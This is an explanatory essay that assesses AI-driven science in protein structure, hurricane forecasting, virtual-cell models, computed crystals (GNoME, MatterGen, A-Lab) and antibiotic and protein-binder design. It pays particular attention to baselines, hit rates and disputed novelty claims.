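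An X-ray experiment yields a map of where a protein's electrons are, and the experimenter fits atoms into the map. The published structure is therefore partly an interpretation, and some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold's prediction might be right where it differed from the published structure. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this by comparing predictions with 102 maps that they had calculated without using the published structures. They had used AlphaFold's predictions to help make the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

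The published structures still fitted much better. Their average correlation with the maps was 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions. Bending each prediction to remove large-scale distortions raised its figure only to 0.67. The team also measured how far the predicted positions were from the published ones:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Typical (median) error | Share of positions off by more than 2 Å |
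|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, crystallised in two ways | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row shows how much a protein's shape varies between experiments. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions were typically off by twice that. An error of 1 Å hardly matters to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket. In AlphaFold's predictions, 7% of the side chains (the groups that stick out from the main chain) clearly conflicted with the maps, and the share was the same among those the original papers singled out as important.

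The sample also made AlphaFold look better, because 86% of the amino acids in it had confidence scores above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Many of the lower-scoring regions in human proteins have no fixed shape to predict. But the confidence scores did separate good predictions from bad ones, so AlphaFold users, unlike DFT users, get an estimate of the error in each new case.

### What the protein archive leaves out

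A crystal usually holds a protein in one shape, so the archive contains little information about how proteins move. Kohli lists how proteins change shape among the open problems. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, predicts a range of shapes for each protein, but Microsoft had to train it largely on simulations. It can therefore reproduce errors in the simulations as well as make its own.

Binding is hard to predict for a similar reason. The archive contains far fewer structures of proteins holding drug-like molecules than of proteins on their own, and many of the structures with such molecules are nearly identical. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. In 2025 researchers at the University of Basel tested it and similar models by replacing the amino acids that line a binding pocket with others that could not hold the molecule. The models often still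 put the molecule in the pocket, probably because they had memorised where such molecules usually go without learning what keeps them there.

Mutations are hard for AlphaFold because it relies on a set of related sequences, which changing one amino acid barely alters. It therefore tends to predict the same shape even when the mutation would wreck the protein. Other models predict the effects of mutations directly. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, a model with only 111 million parameters, beat the previous leaders on ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of mutations. Larger models did worse, so model size was evidently not the limit. In 2025, the leading models' rankings of mutations still had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the laboratory rankings.

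So far, AlphaFold has sped up experiments more often than it has replaced them. An X-ray experiment loses part of the information needed to reconstruct the protein, but crystallographers can recover it if they start from a roughly correct model. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes cases where AlphaFold supplied such a model after every candidate from the archive had failed.

### Weather

Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere and have solved them approximately on computers since the 1950s. The solutions are imperfect because the grid is too coarse to capture the core of a storm and because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly. Learned predictors can therefore compete, helped by abundant data. A forecast published on Monday for Friday gets a prospective test on Friday at no extra cost, because weather agencies measure the atmosphere anyway.

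*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which contains none of the equations. The model takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, reaching 15 days in 60 steps. Each snapshot contains 84 quantities, such as wind and temperature at various heights, at points about 28 kilometres apart. Small random changes to the network produce 50 or even 1,000 different forecasts. If 200 of 1,000 forecasts show hurricane-force winds in a town, the estimated probability of such winds there is 20%.

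A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its eye, which the snapshots' 28-kilometre grid blurs, so a model that learns only from the snapshots underestimates storm strength. DeepMind therefore also trained its model on expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the snapshots, but they contain the peak winds. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that a rival AI model from the European weather centre predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. In August, the centre's Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) described a fix in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. According to Lowry, the fix cut the error to a third on storms from 2025, but the centre's test was retrospective.

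DeepMind's own evaluation also began with past storms, though with good safeguards. The team settled the design using storms from 2022, then tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, each time training only on earlier years. The model's five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system.

The live forecasts are better evidence. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest, while it was still in Category 1. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science officer, said performance over a season matters more than any single storm. Space City Weather's *With high pressure dominating Houston's weather, what's going on in the tropics?* (2026) reports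 that in the center's own review of the season, the model's Atlantic track forecasts beat the official ones from 12 hours to four days ahead.

### The 2026 hurricane season

The model kept its lead in 2026. According to Lowry, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones through 6 September. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones, and a weighted blend of several models did best.

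Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* recounts that the center's forecasters followed DeepMind's model closely from their first advisory, while the physics-based models gave different forecasts that kept changing. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), another article by Lowry, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours more than three days ahead. The main physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

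Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of them hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026), so the season's results rest mainly on Pacific storms. James Franklin, who compiled the seasonal figures, and Hogsett, whose new company analysed Isaias, are also co-authors of DeepMind's paper. This overlap is less worrying than it would be in most fields, because the forecasts and the storms' positions are public and anyone can recalculate the forecast errors.

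Forecasters still have good reasons to keep the physics-based models. When Alet and colleagues added their model to the center's usual blend, track forecasts improved by an average of 28% but strength forecasts by only 6%. At longer range, the old blend predicted strength better than the AI model did alone. Blending works best when models make different mistakes. If two unbiased forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average has an error of

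σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If two forecasts each have a typical error of 100 kilometres, averaging them reduces the error to 97 kilometres when the correlation between their errors is 0.9, and to 87 kilometres when it is 0.5. The physics-based models' errors are often more correlated with each other than with those of DeepMind's model.

The AI model also depends on physics for its data. Weather agencies make the snapshots by combining observations with a physics-based model, because no network of instruments covers every point. Dan Brown of the hurricane center makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and warns that forecasts from individual models can change wildly from one run to the next.

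Nobody can fully explain the model's success. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how such coarse data can yield such accurate forecasts of strength. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that not knowing makes him and his colleagues a little uncomfortable. Two seasons of live forecasts are a reasonable substitute for an explanation as long as storms keep behaving much as they have. They are much weaker evidence that a model can predict the climate of 2100, which will differ from anything in the records, and nobody can check such a prediction soon.

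### Cells

Developers of "virtual cell" models want to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change without running the experiment. Such a model would be very useful because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and no laboratory can test every pair in every type of cell.

To collect data, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a gene up or down (a "perturbation"), then count the RNA copies each cell makes of its other genes. These experiments are expensive, so developers first trained large "foundation models" on millions of unperturbed cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect each other.

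*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) introduced a model that beat an earlier neural network, a baseline that predicts no change, and another that passes effects along an estimated gene network. Later tests showed that none of the three was a strong baseline.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models, including GEARS. They used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half.

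The main baseline just adds the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells

The results are logarithms of RNA levels. If a gene is at 3 in untreated cells, 4 after A and 5 after B, the baseline predicts 6 after both. In base 2, A doubles the level, B quadruples it, and the baseline predicts that both together multiply it by eight. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

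Addition is hard to beat because the effects of perturbing two genes usually do add up. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the team found only 5,035 clear departures from addition, or 4%. A biologist would want a model mainly to predict these exceptions, but none of the seven models identified them better than the baseline that predicts no change. For most genes, three of the foundation models made nearly the same prediction whatever the perturbation.

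The team then tested whether the models could predict the effects of turning down genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the models it could test on this task consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the perturbations in the training data. A linear model that also used perturbation experiments on a different type of cell beat everything else. The developers had plenty of data, but most of it was the wrong kind, because training on millions of undisturbed cells had helped very little.

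The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which may behave oddly. It was otherwise careful, and the team asked the models' developers to review its code. Other studies have found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a Pfizer study, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep models with another simple baseline. *Systema* (2025) found that averages performed about as well as three leading models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) extended the finding to a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a treatment already tried on other groups.

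### The argument about scores

Defenders of the deep models object to how these studies score predictions. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each and leaves the rest alone. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' main measure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each gene. Predicting no change gives an error of √20, or about 4.5. A model that gets all 20 genes exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 980 has an error of about 4.7, so it scores worse than predicting no change, even though it found every gene a biologist would care about.

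The objection is fair in principle, but it doesn't explain the seven models' poor scores, because the team got the same overall result when it scored only the genes that changed most. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, cites several recent benchmarks that use other measures, on which foundation models do better. It concludes that the question remains open and recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended use.

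The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to create an equivalent of CASP for the field. Its Virtual Cell Challenge opened in June 2025 with a first prize of $100,000. The institute measured how human embryonic stem cells respond when researchers turn down each of 300 genes, and kept some of the results secret for the final test. It scored entrants on whether they identified the genes that changed, whether they could tell one perturbation from another, and how large their average error was. Some entrants found they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions in ways that had no biological basis, which was much harder to do in CASP because it scored distances between atoms. The organisers added a prize for doing well on a wider set of measures.

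Newer models have improved in a way that fits Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' results. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) pools data from many perturbation experiments instead of using data from undisturbed cells. It reports better predictions than earlier methods, though only for perturbations already tried in one of those experiments. Developers have also begun to compare their models with stronger baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025), for example, includes the linear model in its comparisons. But Stanford HAI concluded in 2026 that virtual cells still need experimental validation. Biologists should treat their predictions as suggestions for what to test.

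### A checklist for judging a field's data

| Question | Protein shapes | Hurricanes | Gene perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many independent examples are there? | About 170,000 | Decades of snapshots, nearly 5,000 storms | 162 for training in the two-gene test |
| Do they record the thing to be predicted? | Shape yes, motion rarely | Yes, once storm records supply peak winds | Yes, but in few types of cell |
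| Do new cases resemble them? | Usually, if related sequences exist | Usually | Often not |
| Is there an agreed score that is hard to game? | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Does the model beat the simplest rival? | Easily | Yes | Not consistently |
| How soon can a new prediction be tested? | Months to years | Days | Weeks to months |

The first row is easy to get wrong. The Virtual Cell Challenge dataset covers about 300,000 cells but only 300 perturbations. Measuring another thousand cells with the same gene turned down makes that one example more precise without adding a new one. Likewise, a thousand snapshots of one hurricane are much less useful than one snapshot each of a thousand hurricanes.

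For the third row, an outsider can ask the developers to hold back whole groups of data from training, such as a family of proteins, a year of storms or a type of cell, and see how much the error grows. If they have only held back random examples, the training data probably contained near-copies of the test cases, and the published accuracy is higher than the model would achieve on anything new.

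A bad answer in one row may be fixable, since ten megabytes of storm records were enough to correct DeepMind's wind speeds. Funders can also use it to decide what to fund. For virtual cells, the evidence favours funding perturbation experiments in many more cell types before larger models.

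## Count how many predictions survive the laboratory

In 2025 James Collins's group at MIT used AI to design antibiotics against gonorrhoea. Its programs generated about 7 million molecules, and machine-learning models narrowed them down to about 1,000. The researchers asked suppliers to make 80 of these, but the suppliers could make only two. One of the two killed the bacteria in a dish and in infected mice.

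This success rate could be one in two, one in 80 or one in 7 million, depending on what is counted. Strictly, the hit rate was 50%, because a hit rate is the share of tested predictions that pass a stated laboratory criterion, and one of the two tested did. But a chemist who plans to order molecules from the same programs should expect a rate closer to one in 80. Two tests are also far too few to measure a rate, because this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

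Five questions help in reading a hit rate:

| Question | How the answer can change the picture |
|---|---|
| How many predictions did the method make? | The rest of a long list may be much worse than the part that someone tested |
| How many did anyone test, and who chose them? | If experts picked the likeliest ones, some of the credit is theirs |
| What counted as a hit? | A weak effect at a very high dose may pass |
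| Were the hits new? | A model can rediscover something in its training data |
| How often does the simplest method succeed? | A hit rate of 20% is worthless if one random pick in five works |

### A 95% accurate screen that is mostly wrong

Suppose a program screens a million molecules, 1,000 of which would work. It accepts 95% of those that would work and rejects 95% of those that wouldn't.

| | Would work | Wouldn't work | Total |
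|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Rejected | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 accepted molecules would work, so the hit rate is 1.9%. The duds outnumber the good molecules by 999 to one, and 5% of a huge number of duds is still a lot of duds. In general,

hit rate = b × s ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of all candidates that would work, s is the share of those that the program accepts, and f is the share of duds that it accepts. When b is small, f matters far more than s. If the program missed half as many good molecules, the hit rate would still be 1.9%. If it accepted only 0.1% of the duds instead of 5%, the hit rate would rise to 49%.

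The original program is still worth using. A laboratory would need about 1,000 tests to find a molecule that works if it picked at random, but only about 54 with the program. Accuracy is the wrong measure because a program that rejected every molecule would be 99.9% accurate.

Laboratories usually test the top of a ranked list, where the hit rate should be highest. Multiplying the hit rate for the best 20 candidates by the length of the list would therefore probably overestimate how many predictions are correct.

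### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

GNoME's developers generated more than a billion candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones. They used a neural network to estimate each candidate's stability, then used DFT to calculate the energies of the most promising. They trained the network on the results and repeated the process, for six rounds in all.

A crystal counts as stable in such work if no mixture of other substances with the same atoms has a lower energy. For example, suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy and the compound AB has −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. A crystal of A₃B could separate into AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, for an energy of −0.5 eV per atom. A₃B is therefore stable if its energy is −0.52 eV per atom, but not if it is −0.48. Small errors can change whether a crystal counts as stable, and the network's typical error is 0.011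 eV per atom.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports a "hit rate" above 80% when the network had a crystal's structure to work from, and 33% when it had only the chemical formula. The rate in earlier searches was about 1%. But a hit here is a prediction that matched a density functional theory (DFT) calculation, so the rate measures agreement between two calculations. The team also recalculated some of the crystals with a more accurate functional, and about 85% of those were still stable.

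The 2.2 million structures were stable compared with the crystals already in the databases, but only 381,000 remain stable when they are also compared with each other. Later discoveries will displace some of these too, just as GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 that earlier databases had listed as stable.

The 736 crystals that other laboratories made are the only experimental evidence on this list. They are good evidence that GNoME can find real compounds, because chemists made them for their own reasons and the developers had started from databases frozen in March 2021. But nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted crystals, so 736 out of 381,000, or 0.2%, is not a hit rate. The others may also be harder to make, since chemists tend to attempt crystals they expect to be able to make.

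Calculating GNoME's true hit rate would require knowing which of its crystals chemists had tried and failed to make, and chemists rarely publish failures. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central register where developers would record every AI-generated hypothesis in advance, which would at least show how many were made. Failures are also useful for training models. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failed reactions chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did.

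Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, estimates that GNoME delivered the equivalent of 800 years of progress in a day. Dividing 380,000 crystals by 800 years gives 475 a year, so he is counting each computed crystal as equal to one that people had found by slower methods. He acknowledges that laboratories still have to make the best candidates and test their properties.

### Novel, feasible and useful

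Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experienced materials chemists, went through GNoME's list by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they argue that a predicted material should be novel, feasible to make and useful, and they report scant evidence of compounds that were all three.

Some entries in GNoME's list have obvious problems. About 42,000, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, technetium or plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, yet the list has more than 6,700 actinium compounds. Another entry, TbSmF₃₀, has far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and much of the excess sits in the crystal as fluorine molecules.

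Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random, because looking for problems is a biased way to judge a list. For each of the ten, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually with different elements. Ten is a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if fewer than about three-quarters of the list had such a match. A new combination of elements in a known structure can still be a new compound, and they were impressed that GNoME had found one in a complicated family of alloys. But such a compound is a smaller advance than the phrase "2.2 million new materials" suggests.

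Their most serious objection concerns disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements are distributed at random over the same set of positions. DFT requires a specific atom at each position, so databases of calculations contain only ordered patterns. A known disordered crystal then looks like a new one when its elements are arranged in an ordered pattern.

Temperature explains why the ordered pattern often doesn't form. When two elements share positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by kT ln 2 for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. In a furnace at 1,000 °C that is about 0.076 eV. GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, with terbium and samarium in separate positions. Two of its five atoms are in positions that the metals could share, so disorder would lower the free energy by 0.03 eV per atom, nearly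 three times the network's typical error. To be stable at that temperature, an ordered pattern would have to lower the energy by more than that, which is very unlikely for two metals as similar as terbium and samarium. The standard calculation leaves out this effect because it is for absolute zero, where kT ln 2 is zero.

Estimates of how much of GNoME's list has this problem vary widely. For *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026), Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues wrote a program that looks for known disordered versions of predicted crystals. It found one for only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME crystals. They treat this as a lower bound because GNoME covered many combinations of elements that experimenters haven't tried, and the databases the program searches can't contain disordered versions that nobody has made.

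In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a crystal would be disordered if made. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery*, more than 80% of the predicted materials in one dataset showed signs of disorder. This figure is itself computed, but it is plausible because *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* reports some form of disorder in about half the entries in the main database of measured crystals.

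### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robots to try to make crystals that had been predicted by calculation. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues chose 58 targets that calculations showed to be stable or very nearly stable and that should survive in air. A model trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots followed the recipe, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays, and software identified the crystals from the pattern. If less than half the sample was the target, another program suggested a new recipe.

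The A-Lab reported making 41 of the 58 targets in 17 days. Five other figures for the same experiment are just as easy to defend or attack:

| What counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes that produced their target | 130 of 355 | 37% |
| Targets that the robots reported making | 41 of 58 | 71% |
| The same, if the target must be over half the sample | 34 of 58 | 59% |
| Adding two made with human help and dropping three with doubtful calculations | 43 of 55 | 78% |
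| Successes that the team upheld in a later correction | 36 of 57 | 63% |
| New materials, according to critics | 0 of 58 | 0% |

The 78% figure is the least useful for forecasting. The team dropped three targets because it concluded afterwards that the calculations behind them were probably wrong, but anyone using such calculations to choose targets won't know in advance which ones are wrong. The original paper also found no clear link between a target's predicted stability and whether the robots could make it. All the targets were close to stable, so this shows only that the calculations couldn't rank targets within that narrow range, not that they are worthless. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures.

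The zero comes from Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They re-examined the X-ray patterns and found problems with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly. In 24 there was no evidence that the elements were in the predicted order, and a disordered version was usually known already. In eight, the A-Lab had fitted the data with a different structure from the one predicted, and three products were correctly identified but already in the literature. (Some had more than one problem.)

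Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes almost linearly with the share of nickel. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms should measure 4.214 − ¼ × 0.042, or about 4.203. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, so the robots had made this random mixture, which chemists have studied for many years.

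Five other products belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt. In some of these, X-rays are little help in identifying how the atoms are ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 electrons to antimony's 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. The predicted order could be there, but Leeman and colleagues reasonably expect anyone who announces a new material to rule out the known one first.

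Leeman and colleagues had to read the data off published graphs, so their fits are approximate, but later studies support their doubts about novelty. Yamazaki and colleagues' program found known disordered versions of 21 of the 35 products they checked, including three that Leeman and colleagues had suspected but couldn't identify. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that found a close relative of all 43 products within a few seconds. Most of those relatives had somewhat different compositions, so they don't prove that every product was already known, but the A-Lab's team could have used such a quick search to learn that some products might not be new before the robots started.

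Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues eventually published *Author Correction*, which explains that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected title no longer contains the word. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 products and that the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data, which leaves 57 targets if nothing else changed.

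The two sides still disagree about how many products the software identified correctly, but the correction withdraws the claim that mattered most to people looking for new materials. The experiment is reasonable evidence that robots can quickly make powders of a chosen composition. It is also slightly better evidence for the predictions than the zero suggests, because three of the compounds were real but missing from the training data. Other chemists had reported them only after GNoME's developers took their snapshot of the database.

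### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates candidate crystals with properties the user specifies. The company's account of the system, also titled *MatterGen*, describes a search for crystals that are extremely hard to compress, in which screening ran out of known candidates while MatterGen kept generating new ones. Its developers knew about the problem of disorder and wrote a program to recognise ordered and disordered versions of the same crystal.

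To test MatterGen in the laboratory, its developers set a target bulk modulus (a measure of how strongly a crystal resists compression) of 200 GPa. The model generated TaCr₂O₆. Their collaborators made a disordered version and measured 169 GPa, about 15% below the target.

Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new. In 1971, chemists reported a crystal with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and others worked out its structure a year later. Its repeating unit matches that of Microsoft's product to within 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in the other. The two descriptions put the oxygen atoms in positions that look different but match when one crystal is turned by 90 degrees. The earlier crystal was also in the list of known crystals that the developers had used to check for novelty.

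Microsoft's composition has two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, a ratio nobody had reported before. But Juelsholt reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data and found about 57 chromium atoms for every 43 tantalum atoms, which is closer to the ratio in the crystal from 1971. He attributed the remaining chromium to an impurity. Microsoft's analysis had assumed that the atoms don't vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated ratio. Juelsholt's model fits the data better, but he had to guess some details of the instrument and warns that his ratio could also be inaccurate. He did not contact MatterGen's developers before publishing.

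Chemists can blend tantalum and chromium oxides in endless proportions, so a new ratio alone is not much of a novelty. It would be more valuable if it gave a better material, but the known crystal has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the 169 GPa Microsoft measured for the new one. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, presents the case as a sign that disorder is still hard for generative models.

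One compound can't establish how often this happens. Juelsholt looked through MatterGen's other published proposals and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. Yamazaki and colleagues' program linked 3.7% of 10,000 crystals from MatterGen to known disordered ones, compared with 1.0% for WyFormer, a model that builds crystals from symmetry rules and was trained on the same data. Both figures are lower bounds, for the same reason as GNoME's 0.73%. Still, the difference between them is some evidence that developers can reduce the problem by changing how a model represents crystals.

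### Antibiotics

Antibiotics give clearer hit rates than crystals, because chemists can identify a small molecule reliably and bacteria in a dish either grow or don't. The best-known early example also had an unusually good baseline. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, Regina Barzilay, Collins and others at MIT trained a network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*. Of these, 120 (5%) had stopped it growing. The network then ranked 6,111 compounds in a library of drugs and abandoned drug candidates. The team tested 99 of the highest-ranked, of which 51 worked, and 63 of the lowest-ranked, of which two worked.

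The hit rate rose about tenfold, from 5% to 52%. One of the 51 hits was a compound that drug developers had once studied for diabetes. It looked unlike existing antibiotics and killed many drug-resistant bacteria, and the team named it halicin.

Kohli describes halicin as the kind of discovery that is inaccessible or prohibitively difficult with traditional methods. That seems too strong, because a laboratory that had already tested 2,335 molecules could have tested another 6,111. The description better fits the team's next step, when the network ranked 107 million molecules from an online catalogue. The team tested 23 of them, and eight worked against at least one species of bacteria.

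All of these molecules already existed or were in a catalogue. Generative models can propose molecules that nobody has made, but then someone has to make them. Besides the gonorrhoea project, Collins's group generated more than 29 million molecules to attack *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and hospital infections. It narrowed them to about 90, obtained 22 and found six that worked against drug-resistant strains. Across both projects, seven of 24 molecules (29%) worked, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 13% to 51%.

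SyntheMol, a program from researchers at Stanford and McMaster University, avoids much of the difficulty of making molecules by designing them only from parts a supplier sells and reactions the supplier knows how to run.

| Project | Selected | Made | Active | Active, as a share of those made | Active, as a share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins's group, gonorrhoea (2025) | 80 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
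| Collins's group, *S. aureus* (2025) | About 90 | 22 | 6 | 27% | 7% |
| SyntheMol, *Acinetobacter baumannii* (2024) | 70 | 58 | 6 | 10% | 9% |

SyntheMol has the lowest hit rate of the three by the usual definition, but the highest as a share of the molecules selected. Even this comparison understates SyntheMol's performance, because its target, *Acinetobacter*, has an outer membrane that keeps most drugs out, and *Staphylococcus* doesn't. When the developers used a later version of SyntheMol against *Staphylococcus* in 2025, 13 of the 79 molecules they made were active, and seven of those were structurally new.

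Killing bacteria in a dish is easy, and even bleach can do it. A drug also has to spare human cells and reach the infection before the body breaks it down. Collins's group tested the best molecule from each of its two projects in mice, and both reduced the infections, which is much stronger evidence than killing bacteria in a dish. Success in mice doesn't establish that a drug will work in patients, and halicin is still not an approved medicine.

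### Designed proteins and antibodies

Protein designers often want to make binders, proteins that attach to a chosen place on another protein, for example to stop a virus from entering a cell. The share of designs that attach has risen greatly. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designing binders from the target's structure alone. The group tested 15,000 to 100,000 designs for each target, and typically fewer than 1% attached.

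A year later the same group published RFdiffusion, which gradually turns a random cloud of positions into a protein backbone. A second network chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and AlphaFold checks whether they would. The group tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% attached to their target. BindCraft, published in 2025 by a team led from Lausanne, uses AlphaFold more directly, adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold predicts it will bind. On average 46% of its designs attached, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the target.

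These three results appeared in *Nature*, and the trend is far too large to be luck. The exact figures are harder to compare because the targets and criteria differed. RFdiffusion's designs counted as hits if they gave at least half the signal of a known binder at a concentration of 10 micromolar, which is very high for a drug. The share of target molecules that a binder occupies is roughly

c ÷ (c + K)

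where c is the binder's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. A binder with a K of 10 micromolar occupies half the targets in a test at 10 micromolar. At 10 nanomolar, a thousand times lower, it occupies only 0.1%. A strong antibody with a K of 1 nanomolar would occupy 91% at that concentration. Some of the RFdiffusion designs were hundreds of times stronger than the criterion required, but the 19% also includes weak ones.

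Antibodies are harder to design than compact binders because they bind their targets with flexible loops. When Baker's group adapted RFdiffusion to antibodies, it screened about 9,000 designs for some targets and found only a few binders, most of them weak. It then improved some by mutating them and selecting the best in the laboratory. Detailed images showed that several designs bound their targets almost exactly as intended.

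Companies have since announced much higher rates. In a June 2025 technical report, Chai Discovery said that 16% of the antibodies designed by its model Chai-2 had attached to their targets. It had tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one binder for half of the targets. If every design had the same 16% chance, 20 designs would give at least one binder for 97% of targets, so the successes must have been concentrated on some targets. For a drug developer with one target in mind, the 50% is more useful than the 16%, and it would also help to know whether that target resembles those that worked.

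Independent tests are rarer. In 2024 the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio invited anyone to submit binders for EGFR, a protein that drives many cancers, and tested the entries itself. Five of 201 designs attached to EGFR in the first round, and 53 of 400 did in the second. Entrants used many methods, so the results don't measure any one model, but they are a useful baseline for independently tested designs. The strongest binder in the second round was a reworked version of cetuximab, a cancer drug that already attaches to EGFR. Improving a known antibody is easier than designing one from nothing, though it may well be the best way to get a medicine.

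### From a hit to a product

A protein that binds its target may still not be useful. It may attach without blocking anything, stick to other proteins, or clump together in storage. The kidneys remove small proteins from the blood within minutes or hours, and the immune system may attack unfamiliar ones. A binding test doesn't measure any of these problems. Tomašev and colleagues describe a proposed drug molecule as only the starting point of clinical testing that can take a decade.

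A stable crystal is at a similarly early stage. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use. Bisht and colleagues give the example of a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that lithium ions travel through. A model can search for crystals that conduct lithium well, but the electrolyte must also remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and a factory must be able to make it in quantity. No single easily computed number covers all these requirements. Tomašev and colleagues add that some crystals depend on rare-earth elements whose supply is concentrated in a few places.

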